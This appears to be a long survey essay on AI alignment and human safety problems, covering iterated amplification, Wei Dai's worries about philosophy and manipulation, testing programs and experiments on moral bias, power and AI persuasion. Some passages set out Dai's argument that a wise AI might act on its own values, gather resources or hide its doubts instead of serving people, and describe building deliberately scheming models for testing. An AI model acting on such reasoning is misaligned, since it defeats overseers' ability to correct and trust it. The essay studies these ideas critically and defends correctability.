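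In Christiano's own, larger examples, an aligned AI might have to build a new AI or found an organization with a precise and unchangeable mission, and might do it badly. But a human with the same job would face the same problems. He took the same view of knowledge from bad sources. An AI design sent by aliens could be dangerous to copy, but it would be dangerous for people to copy too. He conceded that his definition of alignment would count an AI that learned from such a source as misaligned, but he still thought it fair to set the problem aside because it arises with or without AI. The critic he was answering reported having only a vague sense of which "failures of competence" the test excluded.

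Much of the test's vagueness comes from the word "secure". If the stand-in is an ordinary conscientious person, the test counts almost nothing in Dai's December posts as a failure of the method, since an ordinary person can also judge badly when given enormous power. If the stand-in can't be corrupted, then a corrupted copy in the tree is a failure of the method, and Christiano's work on security amplification suggests that he saw it this way. Neither reading counts philosophical mistakes as failures, because an incorruptible person and all her copies can still be wrong about promises to the dead.

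### Two jobs for people

When Shah suggested training the people who supervise AI, Christiano replied that humans have two roles in iterated amplification, overseer and user. The overseer teaches the model corrigible reasoning. Humans do this only because nobody understands such reasoning well enough to write it down, and Christiano thought the role could disappear if the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's work on the foundations of agency succeeded. The user is the person whose wishes the finished AI serves.

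An overseer must be safe from anything that would teach the model the wrong way of helping. She must not fall for messages that turn her against the group, or have too many random lapses. She must also be capable enough that many copies of her can keep getting smarter. Christiano considered this necessary for intent alignment. He expected developers to achieve it partly by training overseers and partly by using them in ways that tolerate their remaining faults, most of which will never go away. But she doesn't need the right view of promises to the dead, as long as she knows that a good helper raises such a question with the user instead of quietly settling it for him.

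Users can fail in the ways Dai described, such as by developing new addictions or believing persuasive but wrong arguments, and they may also think badly about a hard question. Christiano thought it made no sense to replace users with highly trained supervisors, since the AI's purpose is to help the users.

This division surprised Dai, because Christiano's post on corrigibility mentions only one human. He asked whether the argument for a broad basin of attraction still works when one person trains the system and another gives it orders. Christiano answered that he usually pictured the overseer as something like a Google engineer and the user as a visitor to the company's website. The overseer trains a system that answers questions, and developers build the agent by repeatedly asking that system what the agent should do next to help the user. He acknowledged that the agent would serve the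 user well only if the overseer had the right motives, and that it would probably be imperfect because engineers' motives are imperfect.

Dai replied that this stretches the word "corrigible". The AI will refuse if a user asks for its source code or for help breaking into a bank, and it won't let him modify or halt it. Dai suggested calling such an AI "helpful to the extent allowed by Google policies". Christiano's claim that small errors correct themselves therefore covers errors about what the overseer wants. The user benefits from this only as far as the overseer means well by him and understands what helping him involves.

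One participant concluded that overseers could teach the AI that helping users get what they really want includes protecting their values from corruption. Good teaching would then solve most of the users' problems too, except for harm done before the AI could act. But an overseer who teaches this has to decide what counts as corruption. For example, if Hana's assistant gives her an argument that changes her mind about the promise, the overseer has to decide whether that educates or damages her. The overseer can't leave that question to Hana, because the AI needs an answer before it speaks to her.

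### Harm before help arrives

Christiano suggested several ways to protect users. Researchers could learn more about how to deliberate well and which pressures corrupt values, knowledge that both people and AIs could use. They could also build AIs that better help people clarify what they want. Companies and governments could change the environment in which people make choices, for example through default settings in technologies that might manipulate their users. Christiano thought defaults could greatly affect how humanity's values evolve. Society could also give very wise people more influence by helping them acquire resources or earn others' trust.

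These are sensible, but most involve work by people, and the last requires people to recognize wisdom. Christiano expected AIs to do far more of this work than humans in the long run. He also said a lot of damage could happen before then, particularly if developers deploy AIs that are better at manipulating people than at helping them work out what they want.

Someone in the prize thread thought a method like amplification could make this period more dangerous. Policymakers may avoid an obviously unsafe AI design but be tempted by one that looks safe, especially if they want to win a war or keep up with an economic rival and the remaining flaws sound esoteric. Suppose, with invented figures, that the obviously unsafe design would cause a disaster half the time but has only a 10 percent chance of being deployed. The overall risk is 5 percent. If a better design would cause a disaster only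 20 percent of the time but has a 60 percent chance of being deployed, the risk rises to 12 percent. He acknowledged that the argument applies to nearly all safety research, but thought it fitted amplification especially well because the method looks plausibly safe even if nobody ever solves problems such as attacks on the overseer.

Christiano's side can reply that society doesn't have to answer every philosophical question before building AI. A contributor to an earlier discussion argued that people used to think it did because they expected AI to lock in the answers. An AI that stays open to correction locks in much less. The same contributor granted that ignorance would still do harm in a few areas, such as bargaining between powerful groups or deciding how much extinction risk to accept for the sake of speed. An assistant that waits for instructions doesn't help much with these decisions,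 since the people giving the instructions have to make them now.

### Technology ahead of philosophy

The third idea in Dai's *Three AI Safety Related Ideas* is that alignment methods might speed up the wrong kinds of progress. The general concern, known as differential progress, is that the order in which capabilities arrive matters as well as their total. Dai compared kinds of intellectual progress to levels of the polynomial hierarchy, which computer scientists use to rank problems by difficulty.

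Problems like a large Sudoku are near the bottom of the hierarchy. Finding the solution may be very hard, but anyone can quickly check a completed grid. It is harder to tell whether a player has a move in some game that wins against every possible reply, because someone checking a proposed move still has to consider all the replies. It is harder again to tell whether there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a further move that wins. Each extra "there is" or "for every" takes the problem up a level. Computer scientists believe that some problems, such as games whose length grows with the size of the board, lie above the whole hierarchy.

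Several alignment methods train AIs on answers that people can check, so Dai expected them to speed up progress on problems that, like Sudoku, have easily checked solutions. An engineer can test a new battery or weapon by trying it, for example. Philosophical problems may be much higher in the ranking or outside it, or people may not know how to restate them so that answers are easy to check. Technology would then advance much faster than the understanding needed to use it well.

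A commenter asked why this would matter if the AI was aligned, and Dai gave an example. Suppose nobody has invented nuclear weapons, and somebody builds an aligned AI that is very good at developing them but only slightly better than humans at everything else. Everyone would prefer that the weapons never exist. But if several nations have the AI, each aligned with its user, it will speed up nuclear weapons more than any other technology and make the future worse, even if each user gets exactly the help he asks for. The commenter suggested giving the AI the missing abilities later. Dai agreed that this was possible and suggested another option, an aligned AI that is especially good at coordination.

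The nuclear example is convincing about technology, but the comparison with the hierarchy is weaker. Nobody has shown where philosophy belongs in the hierarchy, and a tree of copies isn't limited to the lowest levels. In a game, the Hana at the top could ask about every move, the copies below her about every reply, and the copies at the bottom could look at finished boards and report who won. For the promise, the copies can list considerations, replies to them and replies to the replies, but the copies at the bottom have nothing like a finished board. This may be the main reason philosophy is difficult for amplification, however many levels the argument has.

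Dai later gave the wider worry a post of its own, *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, published in February 2019.

### Programming an AI to do philosophy

Dai preferred the remedy he put to Shah, which was to program an AI to do philosophy. He had compared this with the alternatives in an early post, *Three Approaches to "Friendliness"*. Developers could solve all the relevant philosophical problems themselves and program in the answers. They could have the AI use human philosophers' minds as a "black box", without anyone understanding how those minds do philosophy. Or they could understand philosophy well enough to write it as an algorithm, which he called a white-box design.

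Dai classed an earlier proposal of Christiano's as a black-box design. He objected that such an AI seems to need superhuman power before it can solve its philosophical problems. Developers therefore can't test it safely, and nobody has explained why it wouldn't cause a disaster before it becomes competent. Iterated amplification partly answers this objection, because it increases ability in small rounds and developers can inspect each model. But it is still a black box in Dai's sense, because Hana supplies the philosophical judgment and nobody knows how she does it.

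*Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, another of Dai's posts, describes philosophy as what people do with confusing questions when they have no established method for answering them. It distinguishes philosophy from science, whose methods are well understood. Metaphilosophy, as Dai uses the term, is the attempt to make the methods of philosophy equally clear, for example by looking for what philosophical problems have in common.

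Dai thought the white-box design might be the most promising, partly because so few people had tried it. One critic later pointed out that Plato, Kant, Hegel and the pragmatists could all be said to have worked on metaphilosophy. Dai could answer that none of them was trying to write a program, but clever people have still thought about the nature of philosophy for a long time without settling it. His own reports also became gloomier, and in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) he said he wasn't making much progress alone. His hope that the problem is merely neglected is probably the weakest part of his proposal.

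Another commenter doubted that a white-box design was possible, citing Derek Parfit's work on population ethics. Parfit, a British philosopher, found that plausible principles seem to imply that an enormous population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives. He called this the Repugnant Conclusion because people recoil from it. Their reaction is evidence against the principles, and an algorithm for philosophy would need a way to determine which reactions deserve such weight. Someone could copy people's reactions into the program, but then part of the program would be a black box.

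In a comment on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, a critic who ran a company suggested that there may be no correct way of doing philosophy, just as there are no correct preferences. He thought people reason badly in long abstract chains without regular contact with reality, and that building a company had cleared up more of his confusions than reading had. Another reader replied that if there is no correct way, the work is more urgent, because people would have to decide which ways of reasoning they endorse before handing questions to smarter agents that couldn't discover the answer for them.

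One critic thought Dai overestimated the difficulty by confusing uncertainty about a question that has an answer with indecision between incompatible ways of thinking. The two feel similar, but more research helps only with uncertainty. On this view, Hana might have to choose whether to be a person who keeps promises to the dead, and no discovery would settle the matter. The critic expected to be satisfied with an AI's philosophy if alignment researchers labeled its training data, since most of them share his outlook. That seems true, but people with a different outlook would have less reason to be satisfied.

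### Waiting

If solving metaphilosophy takes a long time, society could delay powerful AI until it is solved. Dai wrote in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that a defense against AI manipulation might require solving metaphilosophy. He estimated that this could take at least several decades, based on similar fields such as metaethics (the study of what moral claims mean and whether any are true) and the philosophy of mathematics. He also worried about starting a movement to work on such problems without warning its members that they may not finish in time unless there is a long pause in AI development. People whose income and status depend on having a good solution tend to become overconfident in it.

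In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter proposed pausing AI development later, when AI is capable enough to help with the philosophy, and thought such a pause could plausibly do ten times as much good as one now. Dai asked why there should be only one pause. An early pause would create institutions and a precedent, and if it lasted until developers could build aligned AIs with good philosophical and strategic judgment, later pauses would be much easier. The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that the first pause would last that long. If it ends for political reasons after two years, philosophy will have advanced very little, though the precedent might still be useful.

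The case for waiting also depends on the claim that mistakes in philosophy are hard to undo. A skeptic asked Dai why bad philosophy deserved more attention than, for example, economic policies that look good but aren't. Dai answered that a country can probably recover from bad economic policy, but he feared that people might lock in their present religion or ideology to prove their loyalty as soon as technology makes this possible. Another critic worried that supporters of metaphilosophy would use an impossibly broad problem to justify very costly policies. He thought philosophy and politics together could secure perhaps 80 to 90 percent of the future's value without a complete solution. His opponent asked only that somebody work on the problem in case the existing plans are badly wrong. The critic accepted this, though he wanted a much narrower question.

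Forethought, which studies how to prepare for the transition to advanced AI, later interviewed Dai about many of these issues. They discussed whether the wisdom of leading AIs must lag dangerously behind their ability in coding, math and science, and whether a good future requires people to agree on philosophy or whether well-designed institutions would be enough. Societies do function without agreement on ethics, which supports relying on institutions, but the people who design the institutions still have to decide questions such as whether AIs get a vote.

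### Letting AIs learn it

Many people expect AIs to acquire philosophical skill without special effort. *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* mentions an unnamed acquaintance of Dai's who thinks it won't be very hard and has an idea that should work, but is too busy to publish it. The skeptic who brought up economic policy argued publicly that AIs learn from the philosophical literature and that human graders can improve them further, possibly with methods like iterated amplification. On this view, if AIs remain bad at philosophy, people will notice and won't give them power, just as nobody would employ an AI mathematician that was bad at math. Dai said he was uncertain about most of this, and that the uncertainty left a lot of room for risk.

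The weak premise here is that people will notice bad philosophy. They may admire a bad philosopher's essays, whereas a bad mathematician's proofs fail. The skeptic also saw this difficulty, and considered it a special case of the general problem that training on human approval rewards whatever looks good.

*Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for Forethought by the pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, describes plans for making AIs better at philosophy. One resembles iterated amplification and relies on the fact that people can often recognize better philosophy than they can produce. Human philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, not on whether the graders share their conclusions. This produces AIs somewhat better than the graders, which then grade the next generation, and so on up an "escalating ladder". Developers could build several ladders and trust the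 conclusions they agree on.

This only works if every generation can recognize work slightly better than its own. Suppose each round has a 10 percent chance of rewarding something that merely resembles good philosophy, and later rounds never correct the mistake. The chance of getting through ten rounds without such a mistake is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. As with voting among copies, agreement between ladders wouldn't expose errors they all take from the same books and philosophers. The post admits that equally good reasoners might reach different conclusions, so that the best possible Kantian is no better than the best possible utilitarian. In a Forethought podcast episode, Fin Moorhouse doubted that this kind of repeated self-evaluation works well enough.

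Carl Shulman proposed another plan. Developers would train several very capable AIs with different rules of reasoning. One might give a lot of weight to intuitions about particular cases, and another to simplicity. Developers would test the AIs on questions with checkable answers, in fields like math, physical science and forecasting, and then put philosophical questions to the one that did best.

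Bentham's Bulldog thought this was arguably the most promising plan, but acknowledged that the best rules for checkable questions might not be the best for others. In Hana's case, an AI that prefers simple theories might be excellent at predicting which bus routes will close. That would be some evidence that it reasons carefully, but hardly any about how much a promise to the dead should weigh, especially if the answer depends on having the right intuitions to start with. The plan is therefore more useful where people go wrong through poor reasoning than where they start from different values.

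The post puts the chance that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions at about 60 percent, and makes the weaker claim that AIs will probably get closer to those answers than humans. Its most interesting argument is that evolution never selected people for finding philosophical truth, yet they seem to have found some, so a general ability to reason may bring philosophical ability with it. But people have to use the same faculties to judge whether they succeeded, and people trapped in mistaken beliefs would also conclude that evolution had served them well.

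### Weak and strong competence

A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum tried to narrow the problem by distinguishing two abilities. Weak philosophical competence is skill at complex questions that have factual answers nobody can currently test, where clear thinking leads to better predictions. Strong philosophical competence covers all philosophical questions, including those in metaethics that seem to have no factual basis.

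The contributor argued that AIs will probably have weak competence by the time they approach strong superintelligence. It is useful for many tasks, and developers can select for it with problems that look untestable to the AIs but whose answers the developers know. He also thought weak competence was sufficient for building safe successors, because that depends on whether a new AI would do something that an informed version of its users would ultimately regard as terrible, which is a question of fact. So he thought that if developers keep their AIs aligned until the AIs have weak competence, only a small part of the total risk remains. He made no such claim about AIs with final authority over the world, or about strong competence.

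A reader objected that particle physics and the science of consciousness also fit the definition of weak competence, and that an AI could excel at both and still do terrible things. The contributor replied that an AI that did well in several such fields without specific training would probably have the general skill. The reader also noted that knowing what a better-informed user would want goes beyond Christiano's definition of alignment, which concerns what the user wants now. He thought weak competence was very neglected and close to what Dai meant by human safety problems.

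The argument depends on its claim that the question about an informed user is factual. It may be factual once somebody has specified what "informed" means. Hana might learn more by reading a hundred books on death, visiting the grave every week for ten years, or talking to people who broke such promises. If these three versions of Hana would disagree, facts about them don't determine which one the AI should consult. *On the limits of idealized values* raised the same difficulty. Every version of Hana would presumably agree about acts like killing or enslaving people, so weak competence may well be enough to prevent the worst outcomes. It helps less with subtler ones, like zhukeepa's civilization of blissful meditators.

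### Whether an obedient AI can be a good philosopher

Apart from a lasting pause, Dai's main hope had been for AIs that are both aligned with humans and very good at philosophy. In December 2025 he published an argument that had made him less hopeful, because he now suspected that the two goals conflict.

Philosophers disagree about what values are, so Dai thinks a competent thinker, human or AI, should currently be uncertain too. But someone who is uncertain about the nature of values can't be sure that serving humans is right. If there are objective moral truths, an AI should perhaps follow them even where people don't. If an agent's real values are those it would hold after long reflection, the AI's may differ from any human's. Dai thinks a wise human in this position should gather generally useful resources, avoid possible moral catastrophes, and act on the philosophical answers once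 they are known. A competent AI would seemingly do the same on its own behalf.

Training an AI to be fully aligned would then work against its philosophical reasoning. It might come to believe there are no moral truths, because that belief fits most easily with loyalty to humans. It might claim to be uncertain in general but never apply that uncertainty to its own values. Or it might keep its doubts and learn to hide them. Dai saw a similar conflict with corrigibility, since a corrigible AI would have to accept correction from people who are wrong about very important matters. He said the idea was recent and he was still pretty uncertain how much it should change his mind.

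One reader replied that this assumes a single AI with a self and projects of its own. Developers could instead build one system that researches philosophy without acting on it, another that plans on behalf of people or institutions, and simple tools that follow instructions. The reader wasn't sure that this would remove the conflict, and it might not, because a planner that uses the philosophical research would still have to decide what to do when the research implies that its instructions are wrong.

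The weakest step in Dai's argument is from an AI's moral doubt to its independence. A nurse with no settled view on metaethics can still be loyal, and her doubts are a reason to let others check her work. An AI that suspects its training has distorted its moral reasoning has a similar reason to stay correctable, because it would otherwise rely on that same reasoning. Christiano's definition doesn't require an AI to be certain that serving the user is right. Dai can answer that deference makes less sense as the AI becomes wiser than the people correcting it. But that is a future problem, and for now neither the AI nor those people have a good way to tell when it is wiser.

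His point about training holds despite this objection. If graders mark down every answer that questions whether an AI should serve people, the model will learn not to give such answers, whether or not the doubts are justified. In iterated amplification, the model learns from answers that Hana writes. Either she leaves out her own doubts about whether a helper should always help, and the model learns a narrower way of thinking than hers, or she includes them, and it learns that a good helper sometimes considers refusing.

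### Manipulation and the limits of asking

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, accepts a more limited role for philosophy in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*. He sees philosophy as a way of extending concepts to unfamiliar cases, which AIs will have to do constantly. Existing moral practice may not imply a single correct answer to whether, for example, it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, but people may still care that an AI extends the practice in their way. He therefore speaks of "human-like" philosophy, meaning the kind that humans would endorse on reflection, and accepts that different humans might endorse different kinds.

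He separates the capability to do such philosophy from the disposition to do it. Superintelligent AIs will have the capability, because they will know how humans would reason. The main problem is getting them to reason that way, which he considers mostly a version of the familiar problem of getting good work from AIs on questions where experiments give little feedback.

Like Christiano, Carlsmith denies that anyone must solve philosophy in advance. People only need to take the next few steps well. They don't need subtle analysis to see that killing everyone, escaping from human control and lying about one's motives are wrong. People also get philosophical questions wrong all the time and carry on. Many borderline cases matter less because they are borderline. An AI that follows a rule about honesty is less likely to end up in strange cases than one that tries to be as honest as possible.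 An AI that is unsure can often just ask.

Manipulation is his main exception. He thinks it could be an existential catastrophe if AIs systematically manipulated humans, but philosophers don't have a good account of the difference between manipulating people and respecting their autonomy. AIs will be able to predict people's reactions far better than any advertiser or parent can, so they will constantly have to decide what counts as manipulation. Asking people what they want may not work, because some cases will be too complicated to explain, others will leave no time to ask, and sometimes the explanation itself will decide the answer. Suppose Hana's AI assistant knows that she will sell her car if it mentions the resale value first, and keep it if it mentions the cemetery first. The assistant can't solve the problem by asking which order she prefers, because the wording of that question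 will influence her too.

This is a serious problem for Christiano's division of labor. Questions about promises, animals or the distant future can mostly stay with the user, as he wanted. But corrigibility includes keeping people informed and in control, so an overseer can't teach it without some idea of what manipulation is. She doesn't need a finished theory, and her ordinary sense of fairness is probably enough for crude tricks, but it isn't enough for the cases that worry Carlsmith.

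Carlsmith wants to build safe AIs first and then use them to help with the finer philosophical questions. He admits that manipulation doesn't fit this order, because the AIs helping with the research will already be able to manipulate the researchers. He suggests collecting examples of good philosophical reasoning by people facing real decisions, using AIs to help judge work that humans can't judge alone, and letting AIs reflect on their values in a contained setting to see where they end up. All of these seem worth trying. But he concedes that ethics never produces a result that would show who was right, so his hope that the familiar methods will carry over to it is his least tested premise.

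### How much competence before handing over

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that developers need extreme philosophical competence, by which he means something like 10 to 30 years of tricky work. He argued on LessWrong that humans only have to build an AI that is about as capable as they are collectively and that faithfully pursues their interests, even on confusing questions where they can't check its work. They can then hand harder problems over to it, including the alignment of vastly superhuman AI. If humans had to align a vastly superhuman AI directly, he would take the demand for extreme competence much more seriously.

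His opponent objected that this assumes what is in dispute, because building an AI that deserves such trust may itself require the philosophy. He gave about 60 percent credence to a set of arguments that it does. An AI able to handle open-ended problems would probably pursue goals and protect its own options, and people who can't evaluate its answers may not be able to tell. Even if they detected scheming, they might not know how to fix it.

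In response, Greenblatt proposed a testing program in which developers would deliberately create misaligned models, try countermeasures on them, and apply whatever works to the real model. He guessed that if the tests give clear results, developers would rarely need more than 32 attempts to find a set of measures that works. To check the AI's judgment on difficult questions, they could use philosophical problems that people have investigated for decades, and study how well good behavior on easier tasks carries over to harder ones.

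Greenblatt and his opponent disagreed less than it first seemed. Greenblatt agreed that careful conceptual thinking might be necessary and that Anthropic's leaders might do it badly. His opponent thought it very likely that such thinking was necessary, but only moderately likely that it would take decades. He also thought that help from AIs might shorten a pause from 10–30 years to 3–10.

Neither of them could say how to tell whether a countermeasure has removed a fault or only turned it into one the tests miss. The program is reasonable for outright scheming, since testers can train a model to scheme and see whether their tools catch it. To test for subtle manipulation the same way, they would first have to decide which of the model's messages were manipulative.

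## Experiments on philosophical judgment, power and persuasion

Nobody has an answer key for testing a person's philosophical judgment, just as nobody has one for testing a model for subtle manipulation. Psychologists partly get around this by changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of two questions, and seeing whether the verdict changes. If it does, an irrelevant detail has influenced at least one of the answers, whichever answer is right.

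Wei Dai has said he would love to see evidence of how serious human safety problems are. The research that comes closest to providing it was mostly about other subjects, such as the methods of philosophy, corruption among leaders and political campaigning.

### Philosophers and the runaway boxcar

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of moral cases and varied which case came first. Changing the order changed the verdicts of all three groups by similar amounts. It also changed which principles the philosophers endorsed. The doctrine of double effect holds that killing one person as a means of saving others is worse than killing one as a side effect of saving them. Of the philosophers, 62 percent endorsed it after one order and 46 percent after the other.

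In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman then tried to eliminate the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them doctorates, and 921 academics from other fields. Each participant rated two cases from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). In the Switch case, someone saves five people from a runaway boxcar by diverting it onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In the Push case, someone saves the five by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path. Some participants read a Drop case instead of Push, in which a lever drops the victim onto the track.

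On average, participants rated Switch as mildly good (3.2) when it came first and slightly bad (4.2) when it came second. Only 24 percent of participants rated Switch and Push the same when Switch came first, compared with 45 percent when Push came first. The philosophers' verdicts shifted about as much as the other academics', and the sample was large enough that even a fairly small difference between the groups would probably have shown up.

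Wording had a larger effect. Participants also chose between two programs for responding to a disaster, such as a disease expected to kill 800 people. One program would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one in four chance of saving everyone and would otherwise save nobody. When the first such choice was worded in terms of deaths, 79 percent of the philosophers and 83 percent of the other academics took the gamble. When it was worded in terms of people saved, 32 percent of the philosophers and 43 percent of the other academics did.

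Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked half the participants to consider arguments against their first reaction and other ways of describing the case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants spent a median of 98 seconds on the first boxcar case, compared with 49 seconds for the others. They were also less likely to rate the two boxcar cases the same (39 percent did, compared with 54 percent of the others). But the order of the cases influenced both groups to a similar degree.

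Philosophers who already knew these cases, had a settled opinion about them or claimed expertise on them were also no more consistent in their judgments than the rest. Among professors specializing in ethics, 26 percent rated the pair the same when they saw the cases in one order and 56 percent when they saw them in the other. This difference was larger than among the remaining philosophers, but the two researchers made many such comparisons and warn against reading much into this one.

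The 2012 finding that the order of cases affects how many philosophers endorse the doctrine of double effect did not replicate (59 percent endorsed it in one order, 62 percent in the other). The evidence that order changes philosophers' principles is therefore mixed, though there is fairly strong evidence that it changes their verdicts on cases. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reports that other researchers have since confirmed the order effects. According to the Experimental Philosophy Blog, findings about wording look very solid, while studies of priming, the attempt to shift people's judgment with subtle cues they barely notice, have failed spectacularly to replicate. An earlier report that the smell of Lysol sways philosophers' moral judgments probably belongs with the priming studies.

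The participants might not have been making a mistake if they took "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, because the wording would then carry real information. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that they read it this way. If they had, the same wording should have had the same effect on the second choice they saw, but answers to that choice moved toward an even split. Experts on wording effects would also have known that the numbers were meant to be exact.

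### Mixing the order

Order and wording are among the easier distortions for a tree of copies to handle. Some copies of Hana can read Switch first and others Drop first, so that whoever arranges the questions can't decide the result by choosing one order. In the experiment, 46 percent of people rated Drop and Switch the same when Switch came first, and 70 percent did when Drop came first, so the result of a majority vote would depend on the order. An even mixture of the two orders gives 58 percent, but that doesn't show that the mixture is right. These figures also come from different people, and copies of one person might agree with each other far more.

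Other distortions come from the person, so mixing can't remove them. *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility* (2011) reports that personality influenced opinions about free will even among people with verified expertise on it, and every copy of Hana has the same personality. Tobia et al. found that philosophers, like other people, judge an act differently depending on whether they or someone else would be doing it. The two groups' biases were about equally large but ran in opposite directions, so choosing philosophers as overseers might replace one bias with another.

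### Whether thinking harder helps

Some philosophers reply that only careful judgments matter, not snap answers to a questionnaire. In *On Second Thought*, Kneer, Colaço and colleagues (2021) tested whether careful thought changes ordinary people's judgments about four well-known puzzles. One is whether a justified true belief counts as knowledge when the person is right by luck. In five studies with more than 1,800 participants, they tried making people wait, paying them, asking them to give reasons and priming them to think analytically. They also compared people who like careful thinking with people who prefer intuition. They reported that none of this made a difference to people's judgments.

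The priming result is weak evidence, since the priming may not have worked. The other three methods are more ordinary, so their null results are harder to dismiss. But Kneer and colleagues tested reflection only in the sense of attention and effort. The philosopher Antti Kauppinen has in mind a more demanding kind, a conversation in which someone varies the example, draws out what an answer implies and offers other interpretations. Kneer and colleagues doubt that philosophers' own judgments usually come from anything so demanding. A tree of copies could still hold such conversations, because one Hana can question another. The null results apply more directly to a copy at the bottom, who works alone for fifteen minutes.

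Training in philosophy does help with some tasks. *One Way To Do Philosophy* cites a sample of 4,000 people in which those with training in philosophy scored up to three times better on tests of reflection. One test is a set of simple math problems with tempting wrong answers. These problems have right answers, which may be why the advantage shows up there and mostly disappears on the boxcar cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that training with feedback might reduce bias where instruction and reflection didn't, but nobody can supply that feedback for Hana's promise to her mother.

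It can also be hard to tell whether a persistent pattern in people's judgments is a bias. People are more willing to say that someone knew about a side effect when it was harmful than when it was helpful. *A new challenge to error accounts* (2026) describes three experiments designed to reduce mistakes, in which researchers showed people both cases side by side and explained the pattern to them. The pattern persisted, and the people who changed their minds mostly did so about the helpful case. Perhaps the harm is part of what people mean by knowing. If so, training an overseer not to show this pattern would change the overseer's concepts rather than correct an error.

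### Power over other people's pay

A corrupt official is poor evidence that power corrupts, because corrupt people may seek power. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, avoided this problem by assigning power at random. They recruited 478 business students in Switzerland and made 162 of them leaders, each with one or three anonymous followers in the same room. A leader could leave everyone's pay at a default level, give up 10 points so that followers gained 20, or take 50 extra points and make followers lose 60. Some leaders could also take 150 extra points and make followers lose 180. The points were exchanged for money, and leaders earned about $16 on average for some 15 minutes.

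An estimated 39 percent of leaders with one follower and three options enriched themselves at the group's expense. The figure rose to 61 percent with three followers, to 59 percent with a fourth option, and to 78 percent with both.

The second experiment added a public standard of conduct. Before anyone knew who would lead, the researchers asked the students what a responsible leader would choose, and announced the results. Only about 3 percent said such a leader would get richer at the group's expense. The 168 leaders then made 15 decisions in three stages of five, and 72 of them, chosen at random, gained two more followers in the second stage and the fourth option in the third. Among leaders who had not endorsed enriching themselves, 47 percent of those with little power never did it in the last two stages, compared with 19 percent of those with more power. The more powerful leaders also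 behaved worse from stage to stage, while the others stayed about the same.

However, the experiment changed leaders' incentives as well as their power. When a leader with one follower took the extra 50 points, that follower's pay fell from 70 points to 10. With three followers, each one's pay fell only from 70 to 50, which a leader may find easier to excuse. The fourth option also tripled what the leader could gain. The estimated chance that a leader would choose selfishly in all five rounds rose from 20 to 25 percent with the additional followers, and to 39 percent with the fourth option. Much of the effect may therefore come from temptation rather than a change in the leaders' character. This is only mildly reassuring for someone choosing an overseer, since anyone with great power will be strongly tempted to misuse it.

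Leaders' honesty, as measured by a personality questionnaire, predicted how selfishly they behaved at the start but did not protect them from the effect of additional power. If that holds generally, we can learn something about a candidate by watching her behave well with little power, but not how well she would resist the effects of more power. With 168 leaders, though, the experiment could have missed a modest protective effect.

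Power had a stronger effect on leaders with more testosterone in their saliva. Mead et al. (2018) proposed that narcissism links power to corruption, and expected power to increase narcissism most in people with high testosterone. Dolan (2018), in *Testosterone increases narcissism and corruption among those with power, study suggests*, reported that their research linked testosterone to a sense of entitlement and a willingness to exploit others.

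Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the Swiss experiments, and the replication record of related work is poor. Bendahan and colleagues cited a 2012 report that people of higher social status behave less ethically. *Social Status and Unethical Behavior* describes two large replications of that report's field studies, both preregistered, with methods set in advance. Neither found the link. Many other studies only ask participants to imagine having power. *Direct and conceptual replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)* tests a claim that people who feel powerful play better golf and darts, and concludes that the feeling may have little or no effect. Playing darts is very different from corruption, but the studies of imagined power use the same doubtful technique.

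Bendahan and colleagues had criticized such studies because participants only imagine having power and may guess what the researchers hope to see. In their own experiments, leaders took real money from other students, and in the second experiment they did so after hearing that hardly anyone thought a responsible leader would. This makes their result more believable than most of the related literature, though it still comes from students at one university.

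### Fourteen minutes with a persuader

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

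Randomly recruited members of the public moved opinions by 4.7 points relative to the control group. Professional canvassers moved them by 6.9 points, and the best tenth of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament by 7.2. Fifty-six elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points. The debaters helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win a £1,000 prize. AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points. Of the people who initially opposed a position, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI.

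Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them didn't close the gap, but limiting the AI to roughly their message length and speed did. In the first experiment, the AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Under the length and speed limits, the AI moved opinions by 9.7 points, exactly as much as the coached debaters did.

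This partly supports Christiano's idea of limiting what each copy reads. Shorter messages removed the AI's advantage over people, but they still persuaded as well as a champion debater, and Hana's copies have about as long to read them as the participants had to chat. The researchers think the AI's advantage came from making more factual claims, about 37 per conversation against 12 for the slowed version. The experiment is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, because slowing the AI also changed other things, such as how much time people had to think of objections.

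### Truth, falsehood and forgetting

The trials don't cleanly separate persuasion toward truth from persuasion toward falsehood. The topics were policy positions, which aren't simply true or false, and someone who changes her mind after learning good new facts is reasoning well. The researchers had an automated system check the factual claims in the conversations. Across 13 experimental conditions, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims for 75 percent. Accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about equally large changes of opinion. People talking to a persuader who made many false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied.

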